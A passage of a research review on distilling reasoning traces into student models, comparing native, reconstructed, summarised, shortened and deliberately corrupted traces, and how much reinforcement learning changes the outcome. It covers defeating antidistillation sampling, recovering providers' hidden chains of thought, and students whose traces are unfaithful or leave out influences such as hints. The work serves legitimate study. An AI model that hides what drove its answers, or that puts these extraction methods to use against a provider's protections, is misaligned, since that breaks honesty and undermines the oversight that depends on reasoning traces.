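If a teacher's native traces are available, researchers can keep the questions and answers fixed and change only the reasoning between them. Zhang and colleagues did this with R1 and got mixed results. When trained on traces from the writer trained on the 1.5B model, Qwen scored 71.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 72.2 on native traces, and 36.3 on JEEBench, compared with 43.7. Llama scored 50.2 on MATH500, compared with 59.6 on native traces, and about the same on JEEBench with either kind. The reconstructions worked clearly better when R1 had also trained the writer. Qwen's MATH500 score rose to 74.4, above its native-trace score, but the reconstructions still produced lower scores than native traces on JEEBench.

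In November 2026 Shen and colleagues published a broader comparison, with answers from four model families. Their student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, and each version of it trained on about 5,000 mathematics questions. Some versions trained on native traces. Others trained on traces that a strong model wrote when prompted with the question and the answer, or on traces from a 4B reconstruction model that had learned to prefer native traces to such prompted ones. The prompted column shows the best of three writers in each case:

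| Source of the answers | Test | Reconstructed | Prompted | Native |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 57.9 | 45.9 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek | MATH500 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Kimi | GSM8K | 53.3 | 50.6 | 56.9 |
| Kimi | MATH500 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| GLM | GSM8K | 52.6 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| GLM | MATH500 | 29.4 | 26.4 | 27.4 |
| MiMo | GSM8K | 49.6 | 47.1 | 54.0 |
| MiMo | MATH500 | 22.6 | 19.2 | 18.6 |

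The untrained student scored 27.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 15.0 percent on MATH500. Across these two benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, students trained on the reconstructed traces outscored those trained on the native traces in 10 of 12 comparisons.

The same data allow a cleaner test of how seeing the answer affects a trace. For DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, a model from the family that gave the answer also wrote a prompted trace for it, so the native and prompted traces differ mainly in whether the model writing them already had the answer. Across four benchmarks, the native traces produced the better student in 9 of 12 comparisons. But the reconstruction model also saw the answers, and students trained on its traces did better than those trained on either native or prompted traces. Seeing the answer evidently doesn't spoil a trace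 if the model writing it has learned from native traces what reasoning without the answer looks like.

These scores need some caution because they probably depend partly on how reliably a very small model finishes its reasoning and states a result. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent, yet the best student scored only 20.2. The untrained student got 0.2 percent on OpenBookQA, which also has four options. A model can score that low only by failing to give an answer in a form the scoring program accepts. Javaheri and colleagues tested the same untrained model with other prompts and measured 49.9 percent on GSM8K and 26.2 on MATH500. Ordinary distillation raised those scores to 72.3 and 54.2, far above the best students in Shen and colleagues' experiment. The students' rapid early improvement fits this explanation. A quarter of the training data raised GSM8K from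 27.2 to 51.6 percent, and the other three quarters added only about six points. Each figure also comes from a single run.

For programming, Wang trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 steps from sessions in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked as a coding agent. One version trained on the reasoning that came with the sessions, and the other trained on the same answers with reasoning that TraceForge wrote in the style of Qwen models. The version trained on TraceForge's reasoning scored 68.3 percent on HumanEval+, compared with 64.6 percent for the other version, and 59.5 percent on MBPP+, another set of Python tasks, compared with 52.4 percent.

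The difference on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning was also unstable, going from 66.5 percent to 33.5 and back to 64.6 during training, so the size of any gap depends on when training stops. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints, but there was only one run per condition, and Wang's paper advertises a service that sells such traces. The reconstructions may also have been compared with summaries of Fable 5's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The sessions come from a user-contributed public dataset, and Wang calls the reasoning in it Fable 5's own, but Anthropic says that developers never receive the raw chain of thought.

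Trace Inversion did poorly in both of these later studies. In Shen and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek's answers, it raised GSM8K accuracy only from 27.2 to 28.5 percent. In Wang's tests, the student trained on its traces scored 3.7 percent on HumanEval+ and 6.6 percent on MBPP+, while training on TraceForge's traces for the same answers gave 59.2 and 60.1 percent. Researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, and Wang used Trace Inversion for coding, where Zhang and colleagues had already found it weak. Still, Trace Inversion, which produced the best-known result, has not carried over well to other students and tasks.

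### Why a reconstruction can beat the original

Surprisingly, reconstructed traces can teach a student better than the reasoning they replace. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reconstructions leaving out dead ends, which they consider only noise for a student. If that were the whole explanation, shortening the teacher's own traces to their essential steps should help too.

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, tested this on a large scale. Two open teachers, one with 397 billion parameters and one with 120 billion, each produced about 283,000 traces that ended in the right answer. Two other models then rewrote every trace in a shorter form that was supposed to keep the essential logical steps. On average, the short versions had between 9 and 21 percent of the original length. The table gives the accuracy of fully fine-tuned students of the larger teacher, in percent,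 over a mixture of mathematics, science, medical and general questions:

| Student | Original traces | Shortened by Llama 70B | Shortened by Ministral 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

Training on the original traces gave the highest accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. The best students trained on shortened traces kept about 96 percent of that accuracy, and their own reasoning at test time was 3 to 19 times shorter. Training on answers alone was worse, and sometimes much worse with full fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B fell to 55.0 percent and almost never stopped writing before the 8,192-token limit.

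Griot and colleagues also checked whether the short traces did well because short training texts are easier to learn. They truncated the original traces to the length of Ministral's rewrites. Truncation was clearly worse than rewriting for Llama-3.1-8B, but the choice made little difference for the two strongest students. So a good rewrite keeps useful reasoning that truncation removes, but it also discards useful material. This agrees with the finding that training on traces without expressions of doubt made strong reasoners worse, and it counts against the idea that dead ends are merely noise. It doesn't fully refute that idea, because a compressor removes real steps along with failed ones, whereas a reconstruction can be nearly as long as the original.

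Another explanation, which Wang favours, is that students learn more easily from familiar text. A student already gives fairly high probability to text in its own model family's style, so more of the training goes into content and less into style. Most of the successful reconstructions fit this explanation. A Qwen model wrote the traces in all three studies, and most of the students that gained were Qwen models. However, one of Wang's own results is an obvious counterexample. A student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's native traces and answers reached only 47.0 percent on HumanEval+ and 24.6 percent on MBPP+, even though those traces are in the genuine family style. Wang concludes that a strong teacher is needed too, and acknowledges that the experiments do not isolate style as the cause. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, some reconstructions by a Qwen model also beat R1's native traces for the Llama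 student, even though the student and the writer were from different families.

The third possibility is that a small student that imitates very long traces may lose its way or run out of space before it answers. A side experiment by Javaheri and colleagues shows how large such an effect can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on solutions from a 14B model of the same generation, and it averaged 80.1 percent on three mathematics tests. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the average was 54.4 percent, lower than the 70.0 percent the student scored before this training. Qwen3-14B is a newer model that can reason at great length, and the tests allowed answers of at most 2,048 tokens. Javaheri and colleagues do not report how many answers hit the limit, but a student that had learned to write several thousand tokens would often have hit it.

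This could also explain why Griot and colleagues got a different result from Shen and colleagues. Griot's student models saw more than 50 times as many examples and had 8,192 tokens for each answer, so they had a better chance to learn long reasoning and to finish it. If so, a reconstruction beats the original when the student is small, there are few training examples or the token limit is low. Nobody has tested that directly by varying the amount of data and the token limit for both kinds of trace.

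### What reinforcement learning changes

All the results so far come from students that had only supervised training. The reinforcement learning that usually follows can change which traces look best.

Suppose a student solves 10 percent of its attempts at a certain kind of problem after training on native traces, and 6 percent after training on substitutes. An ordinary accuracy test would show a large difference. But in 64 attempts at one such problem, the first student has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the second has a 98.1 percent chance. Both therefore get correct attempts to learn from on nearly every problem of this kind, so further training can bring them to a similar level. The substitutes would do lasting harm only where they left the success rate close to zero.

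Javaheri and colleagues tested this in September 2026, with an open teacher so that they could compare substitutes with the full traces. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. A 7B model summarised its reasoning, describing each step in words with the key results but without the full derivations. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a weak model without special training, then expanded each summary into a complete solution. The student was the base version of the same 3B Llama model. These are its scores, in percent:

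| Warm start | Stage | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | after reinforcement learning | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | before reinforcement learning | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Expanded summaries | before reinforcement learning | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces | after reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries | after reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
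| Full traces | after a second round of both | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| Expanded summaries | after a second round of both | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, full traces were better on every test. Afterwards, the two students were about level on the harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH500, and both were clearly ahead of the student that had no warm start. (These two tests draw on the same collection of competition problems, so they are not independent confirmations.)

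On the easy problems of GSM8K, the student trained on expanded summaries was still 12 points behind and scored below even the student without a warm start. Javaheri and colleagues give this test less weight because, they argue, anyone copying a stronger model wants help with hard problems. A second round with harder questions closed the gap on GSM8K but opened one of about two points on the harder tests. They suggest that a single round may hide some differences.

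Two controls gave no benefit after reinforcement learning: training on the summaries without expanding them, and training on solutions that the weak expanding model wrote without any summary. Zhang and colleagues' experiment needed the second control, which shows that the gains didn't come from the weak model alone. It doesn't show exactly what the summaries supplied, because they included the final answer, and without them the weak model must often have reached a wrong one.

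The team repeated the experiment with three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries the providers return. For Claude and GPT, they also obtained the full hidden traces by a method they had disclosed to the companies. After reinforcement learning, students first trained on expanded summaries again did about as well on the harder tests as those first trained on full traces. On GSM8K, expanded summaries gave worse results than full traces for GPT-5 mini but better results for Claude. There was no full-trace comparison for Gemini.

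The main result rests on a single student model and covers only mathematics and students of at most 3 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5 students, the warm start made no difference, as full traces, expanded summaries and no distillation all led to the same result. Two other small models, Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B, performed too poorly for a useful test.

The gains may also depend on the hidden reasoning being short. On these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's hidden traces had a median length of 175 tokens, compared with an average of more than 6,000 for the R1 traces that Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct. GPT-5 mini's summary of a simple counting problem contained the entire calculation twice. A summary of such short reasoning leaves out little, and a weak model can fill the gaps. Much more is lost when a summary covers a long search through failed approaches, and an expansion by a 3B model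 might not make up for the loss.

Small differences in these scores also have causes other than the kind of trace. Javaheri and colleagues found that, for the full traces from Claude and GPT, starting the student's output with the marker that opens a reasoning section raised the final average by 2 to 3 points, which is as large as some of the gaps between kinds of trace.

### Altered traces after reinforcement learning

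Javaheri and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on antidistillation sampling, which changes the teacher's choice of words so that its traces teach badly. They used three strengths. The low, mild and high settings reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent in relative terms. The students' average scores on the three mathematics tests were:

| Warm start | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
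| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered traces | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low alteration | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild alteration | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High alteration | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For the Qwen student, low and mild alteration lowered accuracy at first, but the drop disappeared after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this defence looks effective only because earlier tests stopped too soon.

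The table supports a weaker conclusion. Unaltered traces left the Qwen student only 0.3 points above reinforcement learning alone, so altering them could remove hardly any benefit. The Llama student is more informative because unaltered traces improved its accuracy by 3.6 points. Llama students that started on altered traces still ended 5.6 to 6.5 points below the one that started on unaltered traces, and below the one with no warm start. Javaheri and colleagues concede that the method can work in some cases, though they suspect that the student simply had a worse teacher. They also doubt that a provider would accept a 10 percent loss of accuracy in its own product to get this protection.

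### Exact traces and summaries in coding and security

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a result that seems to contradict the finding about expanded summaries. According to O'Shei, students trained on exact reasoning traces for coding and defensive security tasks outperformed students trained on high-level summaries, and the advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning. O'Shei does not name the models or give the size of the difference. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it uses it to argue for hiding exact traces.

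The two findings are compatible because the students trained on different kinds of text. In OpenAI's comparison, they trained on the summaries themselves. When Javaheri and colleagues tried that, the benefit disappeared after reinforcement learning. They succeeded only after another model expanded each summary into a complete solution with the working written out. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast without any reinforcement learning. Qwen scored 19.8 percent after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, and 76.0 percent after training on traces reconstructed from them. All three results suggest that a provider's summary is poor training text as it stands, but OpenAI's result does not show that a summary is useless once expanded.

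Summaries also vary widely. Griot and colleagues' shortened traces keep the argument, and a student trained on them loses a few points of accuracy. A provider's summary may only name the steps. The loss depends on how much of the working survives, so a result for one kind of summary is weak evidence about another.

Mathematics and security tasks also differ. A school mathematics problem has a short solution that a weak model can often complete from an outline. In security work, an agent may inspect a system, form a guess, run a tool and change its plan based on the result. If the summary omits the reason for the change, the expanding model has to guess it, and a wrong guess produces a trace that fits the record but teaches a poor method. Javaheri and colleagues expect expansion to work for such tasks too, because an agent's intermediate outputs reveal a lot about its reasoning, but they did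 not test it. Wang's coding results also suggest it would work, although the training data came from agent sessions and the tests were short, self-contained Python problems.

A comparison of exact traces and expanded summaries would settle the matter if it used long coding or security tasks, a large student and a full course of reinforcement learning. OpenAI could run this comparison because it has the exact traces. An outside group would need an open teacher that reasons at similar length.

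## Which reasoning habits students inherit

Test scores don't show which reasoning habits a student picked up from its training traces, because two students can reach the same accuracy while reasoning quite differently. A student could copy the traces' style, including their length, their layout and how often they express doubt or backtrack. It could learn to write out reasoning that is only weakly connected to how it reaches its answer. Or it could learn to leave influences out of its trace, such as a hint in the prompt that changed its answer.

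The evidence differs a great deal between these habits:

| Habit | How researchers look for it | Evidence that training traces pass it on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Style | Count phrases and measure length | Strong and direct |
| Weak link | Change the trace and see whether the answer changes, or check the two separately | Direct for traces made wrong on purpose, mostly indirect for realistic substitutes |
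| Silence | Plant a hint and see whether the trace mentions it | Indirect only |

A student model can inherit one reasoning habit without inheriting another. For example, a student that writes short traces may compute every step it writes, and a student that keeps writing "wait" may produce answers that don't depend on its trace.

### Style

The clearest measurement comes from chemistry. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a reaction. The teacher was Kimi K3, a much stronger open model. For each of 40,000 reactions, it received the starting materials and the recorded product and wrote an explanation. The student then trained on these explanations as if they were its own reasoning, with the product as the answer. In two later stages, it trained only on its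 own outputs, first on correct ones and then on pairs of correct and incorrect ones.

To measure backtracking, they counted a fixed list of phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively":

| Text | Traces with any such phrase, % | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100 | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's explanations | 10.6 | 0.23 |
| Student after training on them | 12.6 | 0.27 |
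| Student after training on its own correct outputs | 13.6 | 0.32 |
| Student after training on pairs | 14.6 | 0.33 |

The untrained model wrote about 3,900 tokens per reaction and the trained student about 490. The rate of "wait" per token also fell by a factor of 44, so shorter text alone doesn't explain why the student used the word less. The student had almost exactly adopted the style of its training data, and the later stages hardly changed it. Similarly, Griot and colleagues' students reasoned far more briefly at test time when they were trained on shortened traces.

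The reason Kimi K3's explanations contained so little backtracking is less clear. Aneesh and colleagues name two possible causes but do not separate their effects. Kimi K3 could see the product, and its prompt asked for a concise text of 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings. Their method suggests a third possible cause, which is that Kimi K3 is itself a reasoning model and the student received only the text it returned, without any false starts from the reasoning before it. Kim and colleagues found that including a finished write-up in the prompt barely changed how often a model expressed doubt. The format and the discarded reasoning may therefore have mattered at least as much as the visible product, but this is a guess because Kim and colleagues used a different model and subject.

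The student's accuracy rose from 1.2 to 31.0 percent after the first stage and to 42.8 percent after the last, even though it lost the habit of backtracking. When prompted to consider alternatives, the student used more backtracking phrases (0.66 per 1,000 tokens, up from 0.27), but its accuracy did not improve.

The student also responded badly to criticism. When told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned between 22 and 32 percent of its correct answers and fixed only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. Aneesh and colleagues suspect that it never learned when to revise because its training data rarely showed a revision, but some of their results fit this hypothesis poorly. The accuracy lost to criticism grew from 4.1 to 9.2 points in the last stage, when Kimi K3 was no longer involved and the amount of backtracking hardly changed. The chat format also removed the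 student's earlier reasoning, so it had to respond to criticism with only its answer in view. Training a student on the same reactions, but with traces full of revisions, would test the hypothesis better.

A different kind of measurement looks inside the models. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, asked whether a student pays attention to the same sentences as its teacher. Their wider aim was to protect traces by deleting the sentences that matter most, which they call thought anchors. In a transformer, attention heads determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and some heads keep returning to a few sentences. Hartman and colleagues found these heads in both models and scored each sentence by the attention it received through them from later parts of the trace. The teacher was a 7B distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B.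 Both read the same 128 teacher traces:

| Measure of agreement | Before distillation | After distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation, mathematics | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation, MMLU | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of top five sentences, mathematics | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Overlap of top five sentences, MMLU | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of shared sentences divided by the number that appear in either list. A rise from 0.33 to 0.41 therefore means the two lists shared about 2.9 sentences instead of 2.5.

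Most of the agreement between the student's and teacher's anchors existed before the student had seen any teacher traces, so the evidence is weaker than Hartman and colleagues' conclusion that the student inherits them. Both models probably attend to a sentence like "Let me set up the equation" because later sentences refer to it. Distillation added a little agreement, but without a student trained on some other model's traces, it isn't clear that the increase is specific to this teacher. The test also had the student read the teacher's text, so it doesn't show what the student relies on when it writes its own.

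### Students that ignore their own reasoning

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to strengthen the link between a student's trace and its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that, of 100 GPT-3 explanations, 42 percent added nothing to the question and 37 percent did not justify the answer. They expected a student trained on such text to learn writing an explanation and choosing an answer as separate tasks.

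Their first remedy was to change how the teacher writes. The teacher, a 20-billion-parameter model, saw the correct answer a* while writing. At each position it chose the token t with the highest value of

log P(t | q, a*) + log [P(t | q, a*) / P(t | q, a′)]

where q is the question, a′ is a wrong answer or an empty string, and all the probabilities also take account of the text so far. The second term favours words that become more likely when the teacher sees the correct answer. One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary decoding, the teacher wrote that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. With the extra term, it wrote that manual labour can cause back pain. The share of explanations that supported the answer, according to human annotators, rose from 48 to 63 percent.

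Their second remedy was meant to stop the student from predicting the answer from the question alone. The teacher also wrote explanations for wrong answers, and the student had to give the wrong answer whenever it received one of these. The same question could now have two answers, so the student had to use the explanation to choose between them. For these examples, the loss covered only the answer, which kept the student from learning to write misleading explanations.

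Wang and colleagues tested both remedies by replacing half the words in a student's explanation at random and having the student answer from the damaged text. A student trained on explanations written by people lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy, so it was largely ignoring what it wrote. Students trained with the first remedy lost more, and those trained with both lost the most. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their being better at answering without the explanation.

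The first remedy deliberately increases anchoring, which Peng and colleagues try to reduce. The more the answer shapes a trace, the more strongly the trace points to the answer, and the more reason a student has to use the trace. But the same trace may be a worse example of how to find an answer. A developer can therefore strengthen the link between trace and answer while making the derivation worse, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

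### Wrong, shuffled and irrelevant traces

If students learn from what a trace says, wrong traces should make them worse. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this with 4,618 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. They damaged the traces in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

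| Training traces | Average accuracy, % |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70 percent of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |

The paper concludes that the structure of a trace matters more than its content. A great deal of false arithmetic did the student little harm, but shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit. Small differences in the table mean little because each benchmark counts equally and one of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the average score by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points.

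The last row is directly relevant to substitute traces. Each training example still contained a correct step-by-step explanation of the solution, much like one a developer might request from a teacher afterwards. The student performed worse after training on these explanations alone than with no training.

These experiments also show that a student can copy the style of reasoning without the skill. After training on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted, the student used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but it was less accurate than the untrained model. Students did well without these words if the traces still included backtracking and new attempts. That may explain why Kim and colleagues saw much larger losses when they trained reasoning models on traces written without doubt. Their instruction probably removed the search itself as well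 as these words.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't reveal whether the student's answers depend on its steps. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, checked traces and answers separately. They used questions about documents and gave each question a trace with two steps that a program could check: naming the type of question and picking out the relevant fact. For the wrong traces they chose a false type and irrelevant facts but kept the correct answer. The students' accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

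| Student | Questions | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | overlapping events | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | overlapping events | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | overlapping events | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | web searches | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | web searches | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | short stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
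| Llama-3.2-1B | short stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

One question asked who else employed a man while he worked at a university in 1965 and 1966. The Llama student trained on wrong traces wrote in its trace that it needed the fact that he had worked at an air force college in February 1959. It then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia, without visibly using its trace.

In most rows, however, a student trained on answers alone did about as well as the others or better. These students didn't need a trace, so they lost little by ignoring it. Only Qwen3-1.7B on web searches clearly needed a trace, and it did better with correct traces than with wrong ones. Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces and correct answers went together in students trained on wrong traces. They took the lack of a significant association as proof that the two are independent, but the test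 was too weak to show this. For the Llama student, the statistic was 2.93 against a threshold of 3.84, so a larger sample might have detected a modest association.

In the most extreme experiment, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Semantics*) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on 30 by 30 grids. The correct traces recorded every step of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether a model's trace was a valid search. For comparison, they shuffled the traces between mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct path as the answer but came with a search through a different maze.

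A model trained without traces solved 10.0 percent of new mazes of the kind it had trained on. A model trained on correct traces solved 79.9 percent, and one trained on traces swapped in from other mazes solved 83.3 percent. When the model trained on correct traces found a correct path, its trace was valid 97.7 percent of the time. The model trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces.

Reinforcement learning raised the swapped model's accuracy to 99.5 percent, but its traces remained entirely invalid. In a second pair of models, trained on mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2 to 89.1 percent but lowered the share of valid traces among its correct solutions from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The check was strict, since one illegal move in thousands of tokens made a trace invalid. Still, these results suggest that reinforcement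 learning will not correct bad habits learned during a warm start, because it rewards only the answer.

Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using only one. As the share of swapped traces grew, accuracy fell, then recovered when most traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. If that applies to language models, a developer who mixes native traces with reconstructions in another style might do worse than with either kind alone, but nobody seems to have tested this.

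It is unclear how an irrelevant trace can help. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens a model writes from the meaning a reader finds in them. On this view, the maze model could be using its search-like text as working memory for a computation unrelated to what the text appears to describe. The model may therefore rely on an invalid trace even though the text does not describe a search of the maze.

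In arithmetic, the text of a trace seems to match the computation more closely. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) kept only the numbers and symbols in traces for tasks such as multiplication, with little effect on accuracy, and concluded that traces mainly store intermediate results. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell to 2.7 percent when they replaced every digit.

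### Why a false trace can produce a faithful student

Swapped traces and rationalizations are both false accounts of how someone found the answer, but they should affect a student differently. A swapped trace is unrelated to the answer that follows it, whereas a rationalization is written to support that answer.

The training loss shows why this matters. Let p₀ be the probability that the student gives to the correct answer from the question alone, and p₁ the probability when it also uses the trace. Using the trace lowers the loss on the answer by

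log (p₁ / p₀)

With a swapped trace, p₁ is no higher than p₀, so the student gains nothing by reading it. With a rationalization that leads clearly to the answer, p₁ might be 0.99. If the student would otherwise guess among four options, p₀ is 0.25 and the gain is 1.38. If it already gives the answer a probability of 0.95 without the trace, the gain is only 0.04. So training on rationalizations pushes a student to rely on its trace, most strongly on questions it can't answer directly.

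In the multiplication example from the first section, the teacher copied 408 from an answer key and then wrote a calculation with the partial products 340 and 68. The student learns from this text but has no key for new problems. If it can't multiply such numbers in one step, it has to write the two partial products and add them. An experimenter could change the 68 in the student's trace to 78 and see whether it answers 418. If it does, the student's answer depends on its trace, unlike the teacher's.

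The swapped-answer test on teachers is therefore weak evidence about students. A student's prompt usually contains no answer to justify, though a user may suggest one or the student may form a guess before it starts writing.

Some rationalizations do teach a student to guess first, as in the earlier example of traces that name an option and then defend it. The student can reduce its training loss on the answer by reading the named option and ignoring the rest. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that such traces do harm. Showing the writer the answer, with everything else in the pipeline unchanged, lowered the student's MATH500 score by 16.2 points. Based on a further experiment, the paper attributes most of the drop to traces that state the answer early instead of deriving it. The drop is consistent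 with students copying the habit but doesn't prove that they do. A more direct check would be to cut the students' own traces after the first sentence and ask for an answer.

A student can also stop needing the trace. When it sees the same questions several times in training, it may begin to memorise their answers. Then p₀ rises towards 1 and the gain from reading the trace disappears. *SCOTT* reports that larger students are less faithful, which fits this account because a larger model can answer more questions without the trace.

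### A passing phase of training

A mismatch between trace and answer may also mean that training stopped too early. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. In one task, the model had to list several people's heights in order and then name the tallest person. All the training traces were correct. The test questions combined entities that had appeared only in separate facts during training.

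They measured mismatch as

gap = (share of correct answers) − (share with both answer and trace correct)

If 70 percent of answers are correct but only 50 percent come with a correct trace, the gap is 20 points. The gap was near zero at first, when the model got almost everything wrong. It widened in the middle of training as the model learned to answer correctly after a wrong trace, and closed again later. On harder versions of the task, the gap was larger and took longer to close.

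Pengmei and colleagues warn that a model trained for a single pass over its data may stop in the middle phase. This could apply to a student that trains briefly on a modest number of substitute traces. But their models trained for up to 200,000 steps on an artificial vocabulary with no natural language, while a student in distillation has usually already trained on trillions of words. More training can align traces with answers only if they are aligned in the training data. In the maze experiments, models trained for a long time on swapped traces never produced a valid trace.

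A model can produce a correct trace and a correct answer independently, so a closed gap doesn't prove that the answer depends on the trace. An analysis of which internal states mattered for the answer found no clear pattern in models that wrote traces for comparing or sorting, but it did find one when the model had to follow a chain of facts, such as from a person to an employer to a city. The models couldn't do that task on new entities without a trace, which fits the earlier argument that traces are most informative where a model needs them.

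### Training students to notice bad reasoning

Developers can also change the training task so that a student has to judge reasoning as well as imitate it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write a correct and an incorrect rationale for every question, with similar steps but different conclusions. The student learned to write the correct rationale, state that it was right and then answer. In a second task, it received the incorrect rationale with a note that it was wrong, and had to write the correct one. It never practised giving a right answer after bad reasoning, unlike the students trained on Bhambri and colleagues' wrong traces.

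The method also gives more weight to examples in which the rationale appears to support the answer. If Lᵣ is the student's loss on the rationale and Lₐ its loss on the answer, the weight is proportional to

exp(−(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ)

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. The sum in the inner brackets is simply twice the larger of the two losses. An example therefore gets a high weight when both the rationale and the answer are easy for the student to predict. This penalises confused examples, but it can't tell whether the answer is easy because of the rationale or because the student could guess it from the question. An empty explanation of an easy question may get a high weight too.

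The students did become more accurate. LLaMA2-7B averaged 52.9 percent over five sets of questions, compared with 44.3 percent after ordinary distillation, and Mistral-7B averaged 61.2 compared with 53.6. The same models averaged only 31.6 and 37.0 percent with SCOTT's method, although *SCOTT* had reported no loss of accuracy. Making students follow their explanations more closely may lower accuracy when those explanations are poor, but the competing team may also have tuned SCOTT's method less carefully than its own.

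Xie and colleagues report that their students' reasoning is also more faithful. However, they have language models judge whether each rationale supports the student's answer, so a student that settled on its answer early and then wrote a good argument for it would pass. *SCOTT* damages the explanation and checks whether the answer changes, which is better evidence that the answer depends on the explanation.

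### Silence about influences

No published study seems to have trained students on different kinds of trace and then compared how often they disclose a hint. Bhambri and colleagues trained students on DeepSeek-R1's own traces, on summaries of them and on explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote afterwards, but they measured the students' accuracy and how readable people found the traces. Giving such students a hint test would allow that comparison.

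Existing hint tests on distilled models offer only indirect evidence of what students inherit. Some of the open models that Young tested, including the OLMo Think models, had trained partly on traces from other models. Under both of Young's judging methods, the two OLMo models disclosed more than half of the hints that changed their answers, so distilled models can evidently disclose most such hints. But the two methods disagreed about which OLMo model disclosed more. These models also differ in size and later training, so their disclosure rates can't show what they learned from a teacher.

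Qwen3-8B is also a distilled model, trained on the outputs of larger Qwen models. In Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis experiment, the patient's sex influenced its answers, but its traces almost never gave sex as a reason. The model may have inherited this habit from its teachers, or the habit may be common to language models in general.

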